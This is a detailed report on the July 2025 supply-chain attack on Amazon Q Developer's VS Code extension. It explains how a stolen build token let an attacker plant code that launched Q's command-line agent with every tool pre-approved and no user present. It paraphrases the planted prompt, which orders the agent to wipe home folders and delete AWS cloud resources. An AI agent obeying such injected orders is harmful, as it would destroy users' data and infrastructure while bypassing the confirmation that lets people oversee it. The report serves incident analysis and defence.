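# Amazon Q Developer and the malicious prompt shipped in its VS Code extension in July 2025

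## What Amazon Q is and how its VS Code extension reaches users

Amazon Q is a family of AI assistants that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells to programmers and office workers. AWS announced it in November 2023 at its annual conference in Las Vegas. In July 2025, AWS unknowingly shipped an attacker's instructions in the Amazon Q Developer extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). An extension is an add-on that a programmer installs in the editor, and it usually updates itself.

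### Q Business and Q Developer

Amazon (2023) pitched Q at launch to companies and to programmers. A company could connect Q to its own documents and systems through more than 40 ready-made connectors to services such as Google Drive and Salesforce. Its employees could then ask questions in plain language or have Q open a support ticket for them. Q used only material that the employee already had permission to see. Programmers could ask how AWS services work, get help with the code they were working on, or give Q tedious jobs such as upgrading an old Java program. AWS later sold the office side as Amazon Q Business and the programming side as Amazon Q Developer, the only one of the two involved in the July 2025 attack.

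Q Developer grew out of CodeWhisperer, which suggested a line or a whole function while the programmer typed (AWS, *Amazon CodeWhisperer is now generally available*, 2023). Such a suggestion does nothing until the programmer accepts it. Amazon made CodeWhisperer part of Q Developer on 30 April 2024 (AWS, *Amazon Q Developer rename*). By then Q Developer also offered chat in the editor (AWS, *Amazon Q Developer is now generally available*, 2024), and Amazon advertised its ability to plan and write new code over several steps.

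The larger change came in spring 2025, when Q Developer became a coding agent, meaning an AI assistant that can run commands and change files as well as suggest code. AWS began in March with the Q command-line tool, a separate program used by typing commands in a terminal. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer announces a new agentic coding experience in the IDE* (2025) extended the same abilities to code editors (IDEs) on 1 May, starting with VS Code. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Q Developer User Guide* dates their arrival in the other supported editors to 5 June. The VS Code extension had therefore been able to act on users' machines for less than three months when it shipped with the attacker's code. Free users had these abilities too, within limits; the paid plan cost $19 a month.

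Both products run on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts large language models, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer FAQs* and *What is Amazon Q Business?*. The models AWS names for Q Developer come from the AI company Anthropic. In June 2025, users of the command-line tool could choose between Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 and 3.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer CLI now supports Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). The attacker's code tried to start that tool, so its instructions would very probably have gone to a Claude model. The editor's chat panel got its own model menu on 31 July 2025, and AWS's *Selecting a model for Amazon Q chat in IDEs* lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the default. By November, users could also pick Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5, both of which the cloud consultancy Classmethod tried in *Amazon Q Developer now supports Claude Haiku 4.5* (2025).

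### What a coding agent can touch

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it makes it an agent by giving it a set of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool on the user's computer and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the user stops it.

AWS's *Built-in Tools* lists the tools available to the model in Q's command-line program. They let it read files, create and edit files, send requests to AWS, and run commands in the shell, the part of the operating system that carries out typed commands. Users can add more tools through MCP servers, helper programs that a coding agent starts through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The shell tool is the most powerful because it lets the agent do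 anything a programmer could do by typing a command, including deleting a folder or sending a file to a stranger's server.

The agent can also act in a company's cloud account. Programmers who work with AWS usually keep credentials on their computers, secret keys that let their software manage the company's servers, databases and stored files in the cloud. In a walkthrough in AWS's *Intelligent coding at your fingertips*, a user who has forgotten the name of a storage area asks Q for a list. Q proposes an AWS command, which produces the list once the user accepts it. A user guide from Kiro Community explains that the command-line tool has no cloud permissions of its own and uses whatever credentials it finds on the machine. The guide recommends read-only keys because they let the tool look things up but not delete anything, whereas an administrator's keys let it do whatever the administrator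 can.

Amazon Q normally asks for confirmation before it takes actions like these. In the AWS walkthrough, the proposed command appears in the chat panel beside Run and Reject buttons, and nothing happens until the user clicks one. The command-line tool is similar by default. It reads files without asking but needs approval before it runs a shell command, writes a file or contacts AWS. Users can change these settings, for example to allow a command that only displays the state of a project and block one that publishes code. If the allowed and blocked lists conflict, the tool blocks the command. AWS added a command for managing these permissions in April 2025, before the attack.

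Q doesn't always wait for approval, though. In the editor, it changes files directly and offers an undo button afterwards, and it sometimes runs shell commands without approval when it classes them as low-risk, according to AWS's *Chatting with Amazon Q Developer about code*. Users of the command-line tool can also turn off confirmation altogether by starting it with the option "--trust-all-tools". People do this because a long job may need dozens of approvals. In the documentation for Kiro, the tool's successor, AWS advises them to trust all tools only in development or testing environments, with important data backed up and with credentials that permit as little as possible. That advice is meant for people who choose the option themselves, but another program on the same computer can also start the tool with it.

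Confirmation matters most when the agent's instructions do not come from its user. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or a comment in a downloaded project, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the fetched material as text, and cannot reliably tell which text to obey. Microsoft, which makes VS Code, tells programmers in *Secure development with AI in VS Code* to treat content fetched from the web "as data, not authorization for unrelated actions". A user who reads each command before approving it has a chance of catching an injected one, though researchers later found ways around the approval step in Q.

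None of these limits applies to the extension's own code. The Run and Reject buttons control the model's actions, but the extension is an ordinary program. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, VS Code runs it with the same permissions as the editor, so it can open the user's files or start other programs without asking for approval. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024), a study of 52,880 VS Code extensions, criticises this design as lax and reports suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of them. That figure covers behaviour that could endanger the machine or leak information, so it does not estimate how many extensions are malicious. Attackers can also exploit legitimate extensions. *UntrustIDE* (Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2024) describes some that start small web servers on the programmer's computer, which a hostile page in the programmer's browser can attack.

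A coding agent delivered as an extension combines a model that normally needs approval to act with a program that does not. An attacker who controls the program can use it to write the model's instructions and choose the model's settings, and so does not need to manipulate the model into requesting an action.

### From a proposed change to an automatic update

AWS develops the Q extension for VS Code in a public repository on the website GitHub. A repository stores a project's code and its history, and each recorded change is called a commit. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people and programs with permission can write to it. Outsiders can propose a change by opening a pull request. The maintainers review the proposed commits, may ask for corrections, and either decline them or merge them into the main code.

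Reading a proposed change is slow and does not show whether the program still runs, so most projects use a build service for part of the checking. A build service automatically compiles, tests and packages code, and Amazon's is AWS CodeBuild. When something happens in a GitHub repository, such as someone opening a pull request, GitHub notifies CodeBuild through an automatic message called a webhook. CodeBuild then fetches the code, runs the project's build commands and reports the result to GitHub. It always sends this report for builds started by a webhook. In *CodeBuild always reporting build status on GitHub webhook events*, a thread on AWS's help forum, a customer had switched the reports off and found that they kept arriving.

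A build service cannot fetch code and post a result anonymously, and no employee is there to log in for it. It therefore holds an access token, a secret string that lets software act on a repository with set permissions. These permissions can exceed what the service needs and may let it change the code. For a personal token of the kind CodeBuild accepts, AWS's *GitHub and GitHub Enterprise Server access token* requires "full control of private repositories", as well as permission to read and write build statuses and manage webhooks. On GitHub, the first of these permissions also covers writing to public repositories.

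The risk is greater because building a project means running code from it, and a pull request can change the tests and build scripts as well as the program itself. If a service builds pull requests from strangers before anyone has reviewed them, a stranger's code runs on the same system that holds the token and may be able to read it. Someone who steals the token can commit directly to the repository without persuading a maintainer, as far as the token's permissions and the project's rules allow.

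To release a new version, AWS builds a package, a single file that holds the extension's finished code. The package must also include the libraries the extension relies on, because VS Code does not fetch them at installation, according to Microsoft's *Extensibility Principles and Patterns*. Users run this package, which may differ from what is in the repository because build scripts can add files downloaded from elsewhere. Someone who reads only the extension's source files will miss these additions.

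AWS uploads the package under a new version number to the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's online store for extensions. Copies of VS Code with automatic updates switched on find the new version there and install it. This gets security fixes to people who would never have looked for them, but it also spreads bad releases. Microsoft has since made VS Code wait two hours before it automatically installs most new versions, according to OffSeq's *VS code forces 2 hour cool down for most integrations*. The delay helps only if someone spots a bad release within those two hours, and extensions from some publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, skip it.

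A supply-chain attack reaches users by corrupting how software they trust is made or delivered. It can begin at any point in that process, such as the repository, the build or the publisher's account at the store, but the user always sees a routine update from a trusted company. The July 2025 attack was of this type and delivered a prompt for an AI agent.

### Where the products stand now

AWS is retiring the part of Q Developer that carried the attack. On 30 April 2026, it announced that it would withdraw its editor plugins, the extensions it makes for VS Code and three other families of editor. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*, new sign-ups through the plugins and new paid subscriptions closed on 15 May 2026, and support for the plugins and the subscriptions ends on 30 April 2027. Companies that already subscribe can still add staff. Q Developer remains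 available in the AWS console, the website where customers manage their cloud accounts, and in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

AWS directs the plugins' users to Kiro, a newer product available as a code editor and a command-line tool. In Kiro, the programmer first writes a specification, which an agent uses to plan the work, make the changes and check them. AWS reserves the newest models for Kiro. It withdrew Claude Opus 4.6 from Q Developer's paid plan in May 2026 and never offered Opus 4.7 there, while Kiro now offers Claude Fable 5.1. The Q command-line tool, which the attacker's code tried to start, became the Kiro command-line tool on 17 November 2025. Users with automatic updates switched on received the new tool that way.

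Q Business closed to new customers on 31 July 2026, and AWS will not consider new features for it. AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change* still describes it as "fully supported", with bug fixes and security updates for existing customers, but AWS recommends that they move to Amazon Quick, a newer workplace assistant. Classmethod's (2026) summary of the changes lists Q Business under maintenance, separately from services with a fixed closing date. AWS's *Services in Sunset*, which lists products with such a date, includes the Q Developer plugins but not Q Business.

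The VS Code extension remains in the Marketplace with a notice that points to Kiro. AWS will continue to release critical fixes for existing users until the end of April 2027.

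## What the public code record shows about the attack

The attacker worked in AWS's public repository, so outsiders could later check much of what happened there. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, did most of the checking. He posted a reconstruction on his own site, mbgsec (2025), on 24 July 2025, a day after 404 Media published the first news report, *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. His company then republished the reconstruction as Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*.

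Bargury relied mainly on GH Archive, a public collection of the events GitHub publishes, such as new issues, pull requests and uploaded commits. Someone had deleted several traces from GitHub by the time he looked, but the archive still had them. It also gave him the identifiers of the attacker's commits. GitHub shows a commit to anyone who has its identifier, even after the branch or label pointing to it is gone, so Bargury could read the planted code himself.

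### From a complaint to a corrected release

The July record starts with an issue, or public bug report, opened by someone using the account lkmanka58. The user accused Amazon of passing off pre-written messages as working features, called Q "a donkey with a keyboard" and urged a boycott. The changes to the code began about eleven and a half hours later. They used a tag, which is a label that points to one commit in a repository.

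Bargury's timestamps, in UTC, give this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | lkmanka58 opens the angry issue |
| 13 July, 19:26 | A second account, atonaamz, adds a file described as a stable backup |
| 13 July, 19:41 | An account named aws-toolkit-automation creates a tag called "stability" |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 writes the planted prompt into the backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the packaging script on the main branch |
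| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request reverses the packaging change |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |
| 21 July, 23:15 | lkmanka58 posts a complaint about coding agents, in Turkish, on a GitHub forum |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |

Version 1.84.0 was therefore the newest release for about 31 hours, though a computer that did not update would have kept it longer. Some accounts give a much longer time. Koi, a company that tracks malicious extensions, wrote that the version carried the instructions for "five whole days", but it was counting from 13 July, when the code entered the repository. Users could not install the version until 17 July.

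The times on 13 July are less reliable than the release times because Git, the system that records the commits, lets the person making a commit enter any author name and date. Bargury found that the attacker's packaging commit copied the message and author date of a legitimate commit by atonaamz, which fixed a problem with code suggestions and changed different files. The hacker told 404 Media that the code was planted on 13 July, so the day is probably right even if some of the exact times are not.

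The pull request that undid the change had three reviewers. Bargury compared it with others from around the same time and found this unusual. Somebody at AWS evidently knew by the evening of 18 July that the reversal was not routine.

### A download that ran only in release builds

The attacker kept the prompt off the main branch by putting it in the backup file, which could be reached only through the stability tag. On the main branch, the attacker changed only the packaging script.

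Koi counted 67 lines in that change. The new code acted only when the script was packaging the Q extension as a production build, meaning one intended for release. The extension would have behaved normally for developers who built it on their own machines and in tests of ordinary builds. In a production build, the script downloaded the backup file and replaced the extension's start-up code with it. The rest of the build then ran as usual and produced an official package.

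Koi says the file came from a repository that the attacker controlled, but the code Koi published downloads it from AWS's own repository. A download from the project's official address is less likely to raise suspicion. A person reading the main branch could see that the script downloaded a file, but had to follow the tag to see what the file contained.

The tag is about half an hour older than the commit containing the prompt, so it cannot have pointed to that commit at first. Since the finished release contained the prompt, someone must have moved the tag afterwards, unless one of the recorded times is wrong. The archive's entry for the tag does not list the commit it pointed to.

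In *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Bargury told The Stack that this was "a sophisticated attacker", despite the ranting. He cited the separation of the prompt from the downloader, the copied commit details, the choice of a Sunday and the study of the build scripts that the change must have required. His argument is good, but the copied commit message would have fooled only someone skimming the project's history. Anyone who opened the commit would have found a release script that downloaded a replacement for the program's start-up code. The change was publicly visible on the main branch for four days, and AWS still released it.

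### The orders given to the agent

The backup file attributed to atonaamz already contained a harmless shell call, apparently left over from debugging. The attacker replaced it with a call that started the Q command-line tool and gave the agent the planted prompt as its task. One setting in the call approved every tool in advance, and another made the program run without waiting for a user. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database of software flaws, the code ran whenever the extension started. AWS said an error in the code stopped the prompt from reaching the agent.

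According to the prompt, the agent had access to file tools and a shell, and its goal was to return the computer to "a near-factory state". It was to start in the user's home folder, skip hidden folders, remove the user's configuration files and log what it deleted. It was also to look for AWS accounts set up on the machine and use them to shut down servers, delete stored files and remove user accounts in the cloud. It was to consult AWS's documentation if it did not know the right command, and continue until the job was done. Skipping hidden folders would have helped the attacker by preserving the credentials needed for the cloud deletions, which AWS's tools normally keep in a hidden folder.

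Sources disagree about how much the AI added to the danger. Koi argues that ordinary malware does only what its author wrote, whereas an agent could discover a user's cloud credentials and work out how to use them. Matt Moore of Chainguard, a company that secures software supply chains, took the opposite view in The Stack: "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." Moore is right about most of the attack, since neither the theft of access nor the packaging change involved a model. Koi's argument applies to the last step, though an extension can also delete files without an agent, and the hacker told 404 Media that the access would have allowed much more damage. Using the agent saved the attacker effort, because one paragraph of English replaced a program that would have had to search each machine and handle whatever cloud services it found. But the attack then depended on users having the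 separate command-line tool installed and on the model following the prompt.

In July 2025 an ordinary malicious program started the agent and gave it orders in the place where a user's request would normally go. Many reports called this a prompt injection, but it was not one in the strict sense, because nobody hid instructions in material that Q was reading for some other purpose. *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* (Willison, 2024) describes a real case that Amazon had dealt with eighteen months earlier, in which Q took in hostile instructions and could be led to produce a link that sent the user's earlier chat to an attacker's site.

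The American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2020), classifies the incident as "direct" prompt injection, along with supply-chain compromise and the deployment of an agent. Neighbouring entries describe indirect prompt injection. In one, researchers hid a command in the title of a web page that the coding tool Cursor was asked to read; in another, a PDF file led Claude to delete a computer's files. The distinction matters because training a model to distrust instructions in web pages and documents would not have helped here, since the model had no sign that the orders came from anyone but its user. The confirmation step could have helped if the attacker's code had not switched it off.

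### Whether Amazon merged a pull request

The attacker needed write access to the repository to make these changes. In the best-known version of the story, Amazon simply accepted a stranger's code. The Stack quoted Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, as saying that a hacker submitted a pull request and "It got merged." Koi also describes a merged pull request, and asks who reviewed it and whether anyone raised doubts.

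In the hacker's own account, the pull request was a way to get credentials, which were then used to plant the malicious code. As mbgsec quotes the 404 Media interview, the hacker claimed to have opened a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access" and to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The malicious code came later, on 13 July. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the pull request to 13 July instead, which makes the two steps easy to confuse.

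AWS's findings fit the two-step version. Its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the project's CodeBuild settings contained an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token, meaning one with wider permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to commit code, which then went into a release automatically. The bulletin doesn't mention a reviewer approving the code.

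Another bulletin from AWS (2025) explains how the token was stolen. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported a weakness in CodeBuild. If the service automatically built a stranger's pull request, code in that request could read the token from the build system's memory without a maintainer's approval. While investigating the report, AWS found that someone had already used this technique to take the token for two of its repositories, those for the Q extension and the .NET software development kit. Wiz, a cloud-security company that later found a related hole in other AWS projects, gives the same explanation of the Q attack in *CodeBreach*.

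AWS's account of its own failure is unflattering and consistent with the public record, though outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind it. Bargury's July timeline contains issues, commits and a tag from the attack, but no pull request that brought the code in. Koi says AWS removed the pull request afterwards, but that would not explain its absence from GH Archive, which preserved the deleted issues. The claim that a reviewer merged the code is almost certainly wrong, and there was probably no reviewer to blame. The attacker bypassed code review. Moore told The Stack that branch protection on main, mandatory commit signing or short-lived credentials might have prevented this.

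AWS has since made the build system's memory harder to read, but some risk remains, so it advised customers not to build untrusted pull requests automatically.

The June pull request is still missing. Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the Q repository that month and found none. He later wrote on mbgsec that he had found no deleted pull requests from June either. This does not prove that the hacker was lying. The "random account" may have had another name, which the search would have missed. An attacker can also erase the hostile part of a pull request after the build has run, so that it looks harmless. The token was also used for the .NET repository, so it could have leaked there, although the hacker mentioned only the Q project.

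### Questions the record leaves open

Nobody outside AWS and GitHub can say who took the token, or when. AWS refers only to a "threat actor". The name lkmanka58 connects the issues, the commits and the Turkish forum post, but nothing public connects it to a person, and one post is weak evidence of nationality. The account and its own repositories have disappeared, but Bargury had looked at one of the repositories the day before they did. The account's owner had created this project on 13 June, called it "code_whisperer" after the product that became Q Developer, and used it to try to obtain AWS credentials for a role of the same name. This attempt was separate from the theft of the GitHub token, but it suggests that the owner was interested in Amazon's coding tools and in access to them a month before the angry issue of 13 July, so a sudden loss of temper that day is a poor explanation for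 the attack.

The hacker gave a different motive in an interview with 404 Media, which SC Media repeats. The hacker claimed to have broken the wiper on purpose, and to have wanted to "expose their 'AI' security theater" and see whether Amazon would admit to its poor security. The code neither confirms nor rules out this account, because someone who wanted to embarrass Amazon and someone who wanted to destroy data would both have needed the release to go out, and so both would have had reason to keep the change out of test builds.

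The role of atonaamz is also unclear. The backup file appeared under that name 44 minutes before the prompt was added to it, and the attacker then copied details from another of the account's commits. Bargury suspects that the attacker took over a bystander's file and used the bystander's work as cover. The attacker could also have created the file under someone else's name, which Git allows. No public evidence shows that the account's owner took part in the attack. It is also unclear who controlled the automation account when it created the tag. Bargury at first thought a person had triggered it by hand, because the archive lists the "pusher type" as "user", but GitHub gives automation accounts that label too. A thief with that account's token could have created the tag directly, but AWS has not said which account the stolen token belonged to.

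Other AWS customers most need to know which repositories the token could reach. AWS names two, and nothing public shows malicious code in the .NET one. Bargury told The Stack that the CodeBuild weakness affected more repositories than these, and that he could see other accounts probing for weaknesses. He did not publish the evidence in that interview, and a repository can be exposed without being broken into. He asked AWS to release the pull requests used in the theft, to say whether the token worked across all its GitHub projects, and to share the searches that uncovered the intrusion so that others could run them. In its bulletins, AWS advises customers to check their logs for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials, but does not give the date of the theft or the token's exact permissions.

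## What Amazon said, and what its critics dispute

AWS fixed the extension before it told the public about the attack. AWS says it first revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, then removed the planted code, then released version 1.85.0. Zenity Labs' timeline puts the removal late on 18 July UTC and the release four and a half hours later. On 18 July, AWS also changed its guidelines for handling contributions to the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 from the Marketplace as well, but has not said when.

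Users could not have learned any of this from the update. Anderson's *Compromised Amazon Q extension told AI to delete everything* notes that the change log for 1.85.0 listed only "Miscellaneous non-user-facing changes." 404 Media broke the story at about 7 a.m. US Pacific time on Wednesday 23 July. AWS published its first security bulletin at 6 p.m. that day, almost five days after the fixed release.

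Amazon's response was slower than some reports suggest. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that AWS heard from researchers on 23 July and released version 1.85.0 the next day, but the public release record rules out that timeline.

### Three versions of one bulletin

AWS rewrote bulletin AWS-2025-015 at least twice in two days. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) preserves part of the middle version.

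| Version | What happened | Why users were safe |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July, 6 p.m. Pacific | Researchers reported that a code change "was attempted" | The issue "did not affect any production services or end-users" |
| Between the two dated versions | Researchers reported "a potential for" such a change; AWS then found a commit | The code was incorrectly formatted |
| 25 July, 6 p.m. Pacific | An attacker used a stolen token, and AWS "distributed" the malicious code with the extension | A syntax error stopped the code from executing |

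The AWS text of 23 July was misleading on the main point. It described an attempted change, but AWS had built the attacker's code into a release and delivered it to users. AWS evidently knew this, since the same text listed 1.84 as an affected version. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, by contrast, reported that the code had reached users' systems automatically.

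In the first version, outsiders seemed to have discovered the attack. In the second, AWS wrote that they had reported a weakness and that it had found the malicious commit itself through "deeper forensic analysis". The final version is consistent with this, since AWS wrote that it had found the problem while investigating the CodeBuild weakness. Corey Quinn's charge in Last Week in AWS that Amazon "didn't detect the breach" and acted only because a reporter asked questions is therefore probably wrong. AWS removed the code five days before the story appeared, although it needed an outside report to start looking and had already shipped the release.

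Quinn had a stronger case against Amazon's statement to the press, which described "an attempt to exploit a known issue". He took this to mean that Amazon had known about the weakness and not fixed it. AWS has never said when the Chinese researchers reported the CodeBuild weakness, so it may have known about the issue before the theft or learned of it only by the time of the cleanup.

AWS also made its advice to users firmer. In the press statement, it called installing 1.85 "an added precaution". In the final bulletin, it told customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0, including copies that other developers had adapted, because they still contained the malicious code. It published the package's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file, so that companies could recognise stray copies. Removing the copies was sensible even if the code did nothing, because anyone who corrected the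 error in one might have had a working wiper.

### Whether the planted code ran

Much of the argument about harm depends on what "execute" means. For the attack to work, the extension had to run the planted code, the code had to start the Q command-line tool, and the agent had to follow the prompt. AWS wrote in its final bulletin that the code "was unsuccessful in executing". Four days later, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry based on Amazon's information. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw.) According to the entry, the code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the Q tool.

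Amazon and its critics disagree less on this point than they seem to. Wiz wrote that the attack failed "due to a typo" but that the code did execute on users' machines, which is consistent with the CVE entry. The Stack reported that "the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customer endpoints", but did not name anyone who had seen it. Toulas mentioned similar reports, also without identifying them. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* repeated both the claim and the same mistaken release date, so it is probably not independent confirmation. None of these sources describes an agent deleting anything after receiving the prompt.

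The bulletin concerns only the planted code, but Koi thought Amazon was claiming that the whole extension had been "non-functional", and reasonably asked why the company was still distributing it.

Nobody has published the error itself. It was more likely in the command that the code passed to the shell than in the JavaScript. A JavaScript file with a syntax error, meaning text that breaks the language's grammar, does not run at all, which would contradict the CVE entry. The build would probably have failed too, because the build tools had to read the file to package it. The code that Koi printed breaks the prompt across several lines inside ordinary quotation marks, which JavaScript forbids, but Koi may have added the line breaks for readability, so the listing does not show where the error was. It does suggest why users would have noticed nothing. Once the command ended, the code ignored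 any error and wrote "Starting..." to a log, and the extension went on loading.

The hacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective", SC Media reported. The Stack thought the error was probably intentional, while Wiz called it a "typo", which suggests an accident. Either way, a flaw in the attacker's own code prevented the damage. *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, instead credits "safeguards". The entry's summary, which is labelled "AI generated", names no safeguard, and AWS has not claimed that one worked.

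### Whether anyone lost data

Amazon told reporters it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". Quinn asked how it could know this, and thought it was relying on an assumption. The planted prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, and Amazon could not search the temporary folders of every machine that ran version 1.84.0.

The objection would be decisive if the agent had been able to start. Quinn wrote before AWS had mentioned any error in the code, and an error that always stops the command would protect every machine, including those Amazon cannot see. AWS could confirm this by reading and testing one copy of the package. It has said that it "inspected the code" but has not published a description of the error or of any tests. A command can fail on one operating system or tool version and work on another, and outsiders cannot tell whether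 AWS checked for this.

Amazon also had evidence that Quinn overlooked. The Q tool sends its prompts to models on Amazon's servers, so if it had launched successfully, those servers would have received the attacker's prompt word for word. Commands to shut down cloud servers or delete stored files would also have gone through AWS. Searching either set of records could have supported Amazon's claim much better than inspecting the code, but the company's bulletins do not mention such a search.

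Even so, the claim is probably true. Wiz, which had no reason to protect Amazon, agrees that the attack failed, and so does the hacker, who wanted to embarrass the company. Amazon's critics have not named any customer who lost data.

The severity score is a poor guide to how serious the breach was. Amazon rated CVE-2025-8217 at 5.1 out of 10, or medium. The public database OpenCVE also lists a score of 4.0 on an older version of the scale, and NVD has not added its own rating. Amazon scored the effect on data integrity as slight and the effect on availability as none, although a working wiper would have made files and servers unavailable on a large scale. The score reflects what the broken code could do, but an attacker able to put any code into an official release could have done far more. A company that uses these scores to decide what to fix first would not have seen that risk.

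### Why 964,000 installations is not a count of people exposed

AWS has published no figure for installations of version 1.84.0. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 comes from the extension's Marketplace page, which counts installations since the extension was first listed. The OECD entry used a similar number to describe "nearly a million users" as exposed to potential harm. Koi's headline referred to a million developers, but its article acknowledged that nobody knows how many installed 1.84.0. CyberInsider wrote that "thousands of users" downloaded it, but gave no source.

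A cumulative count includes people who tried the extension once and removed it, and others who had it but did not open their editor that week. Version 1.84.0 was also the newest release for only about 31 hours. But those hours covered all of Friday's working day in Asia, Europe and America, and VS Code normally updates extensions automatically, so the real number could still be large.

A working version of the attack would have endangered fewer people. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the planted code called Amazon's separate command-line tool, which many users of the extension may never have installed. To delete cloud resources, the attack would also have needed credentials on the machine with permission to delete them. Quinn replies that the attack "didn't need 950,000 installs to be catastrophic", since one would have been enough.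 That is true for a company whose administrator kept credentials with that permission on a laptop.

### The silence and the missing traces

The Information criticised AWS mainly for being slow to issue a public advisory. It called such advisories standard practice in the software industry and noted that an earlier one would have let customers check their computers immediately. AWS's spokespeople gave no explanation on the record. A former AWS manager told the publication that the lack of communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

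One possible reason for the delay, which AWS did not give, is that news of the attack could have led other criminals to the CodeBuild weakness before customers had any protection. The weakness existed in every AWS region. But AWS could have told people to update to 1.85.0 without explaining how the code got in, as it did on 23 July in a short bulletin published two days before it described the weakness. AWS already had the information it needed for that bulletin on 19 July. If the code was inert, nobody lost files because of the delay, but anyone who had switched off automatic updates unknowingly kept an attacker's code for several more days.

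The disappearance of public evidence made the silence look worse. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other activity by the attacker from GitHub, and CyberInsider reported that the company removed all traces of version 1.84.0 there. Some of this was ordinary cleanup, since the "stability" tag led to the planted prompt and people can still install a bad release if it stays online. The removal of angry issues is harder to explain that way, because complaints don't put users at risk. It is also unclear who deleted what. GitHub or the account's owner could have removed the lkmanka58 account and its repositories, which mbgsec recorded as missing, and the attacker may have erased the hostile part of the original pull request.

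Michael Bargury put five questions to AWS through The Stack. He asked for the pull requests, the token's permissions and AWS's searches. He also asked which repositories had been vulnerable and for how long, and what AWS had asked GitHub to delete besides the issues.

AWS has answered only in part. Its July bulletins disclosed some details about the token and the two repositories, but it has released neither the pull requests nor the searches it used. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), a bulletin published that January, describes a separate configuration fault in four other repositories. In a statement that Wiz printed, AWS said that it had audited all its other public build environments and the logs of its public build repositories, and that nobody except Wiz had exploited the fault. Bargury wanted this kind of assurance, but the statement covers the later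 fault, not the July theft.

Bargury pointed out that the attacker could have used the token to put a backdoor on the machine of every developer who used these tools, and asked whether AWS had silently fixed other intrusions. Nothing public suggests that it had. But AWS had just fixed this one under a change-log entry about non-user-facing changes, and customers had no good way to rule out another.

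### What AWS changed in CodeBuild

AWS described the CodeBuild weakness in a second bulletin, AWS-2025-016, on 25 July. AWS had added protections against reading the memory of builds that run in containers, the isolated environments CodeBuild creates. The protections apply to containers in "unprivileged mode", without special rights over the host machine. Wiz found a gap in them the following month. AWS did not present them as a complete fix, because a build still runs code that contributors wrote.

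Its main advice was therefore to stop strangers from starting builds. Customers could switch off automatic builds, block only those triggered by pull requests, or allow them only for trusted users. Public projects that still wanted to test outsiders' code automatically could use CodeBuild to host runners for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, because that setup did not have the weakness.

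AWS also told customers who had been building untrusted pull requests to replace any token that could write to a repository. More generally, it recommended removing write permission from tokens unless it was "absolutely necessary". That may be hard for customers who connect CodeBuild to GitHub with a personal token, because AWS's own setup instructions require broad permissions.

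## What later tests and attacks show about securing AI coding tools

Security specialists disagree about what went wrong in July 2025. Matt Moore of Chainguard, who called AI "the bait", told The Stack that the real problem was unmanaged credentials, poor isolation and too few layers of defence around the product. In ReversingLabs, Casey Ellis, founder of the security-testing company Bugcrowd, also blamed the badly scoped token rather than the AI. On this view, an extension that only changed the editor's colours could have been compromised in the same way.

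Koi thinks the agent mattered because it already has the user's permissions and can work out steps the attacker never wrote down. JFrog saw the combination of agents and editor extensions as a sign that supply-chain attacks were growing more sophisticated.

Each company's diagnosis fits the products it sells, so later events are a better test. If Moore is right, attackers should keep getting in through build services and tokens, and be able to do serious damage without an agent. If Koi is right, attacks that use an agent should achieve something that ordinary malware can't.

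### CodeBreach: another AWS repository taken over

In July 2025, AWS advised customers to let only trusted users start builds automatically. Wiz looked for mistakes in how some of AWS's own repositories did this, and found four active repositories that built pull requests and published their build settings. Each had an allow-list of approved GitHub account numbers, but AWS had written the lists as search patterns that also accepted any longer number containing an approved one. If account 123456 was approved, account 9123456 would have passed too. GitHub assigns account numbers in sequence, so a longer number containing any given six-digit one came up about every five days.

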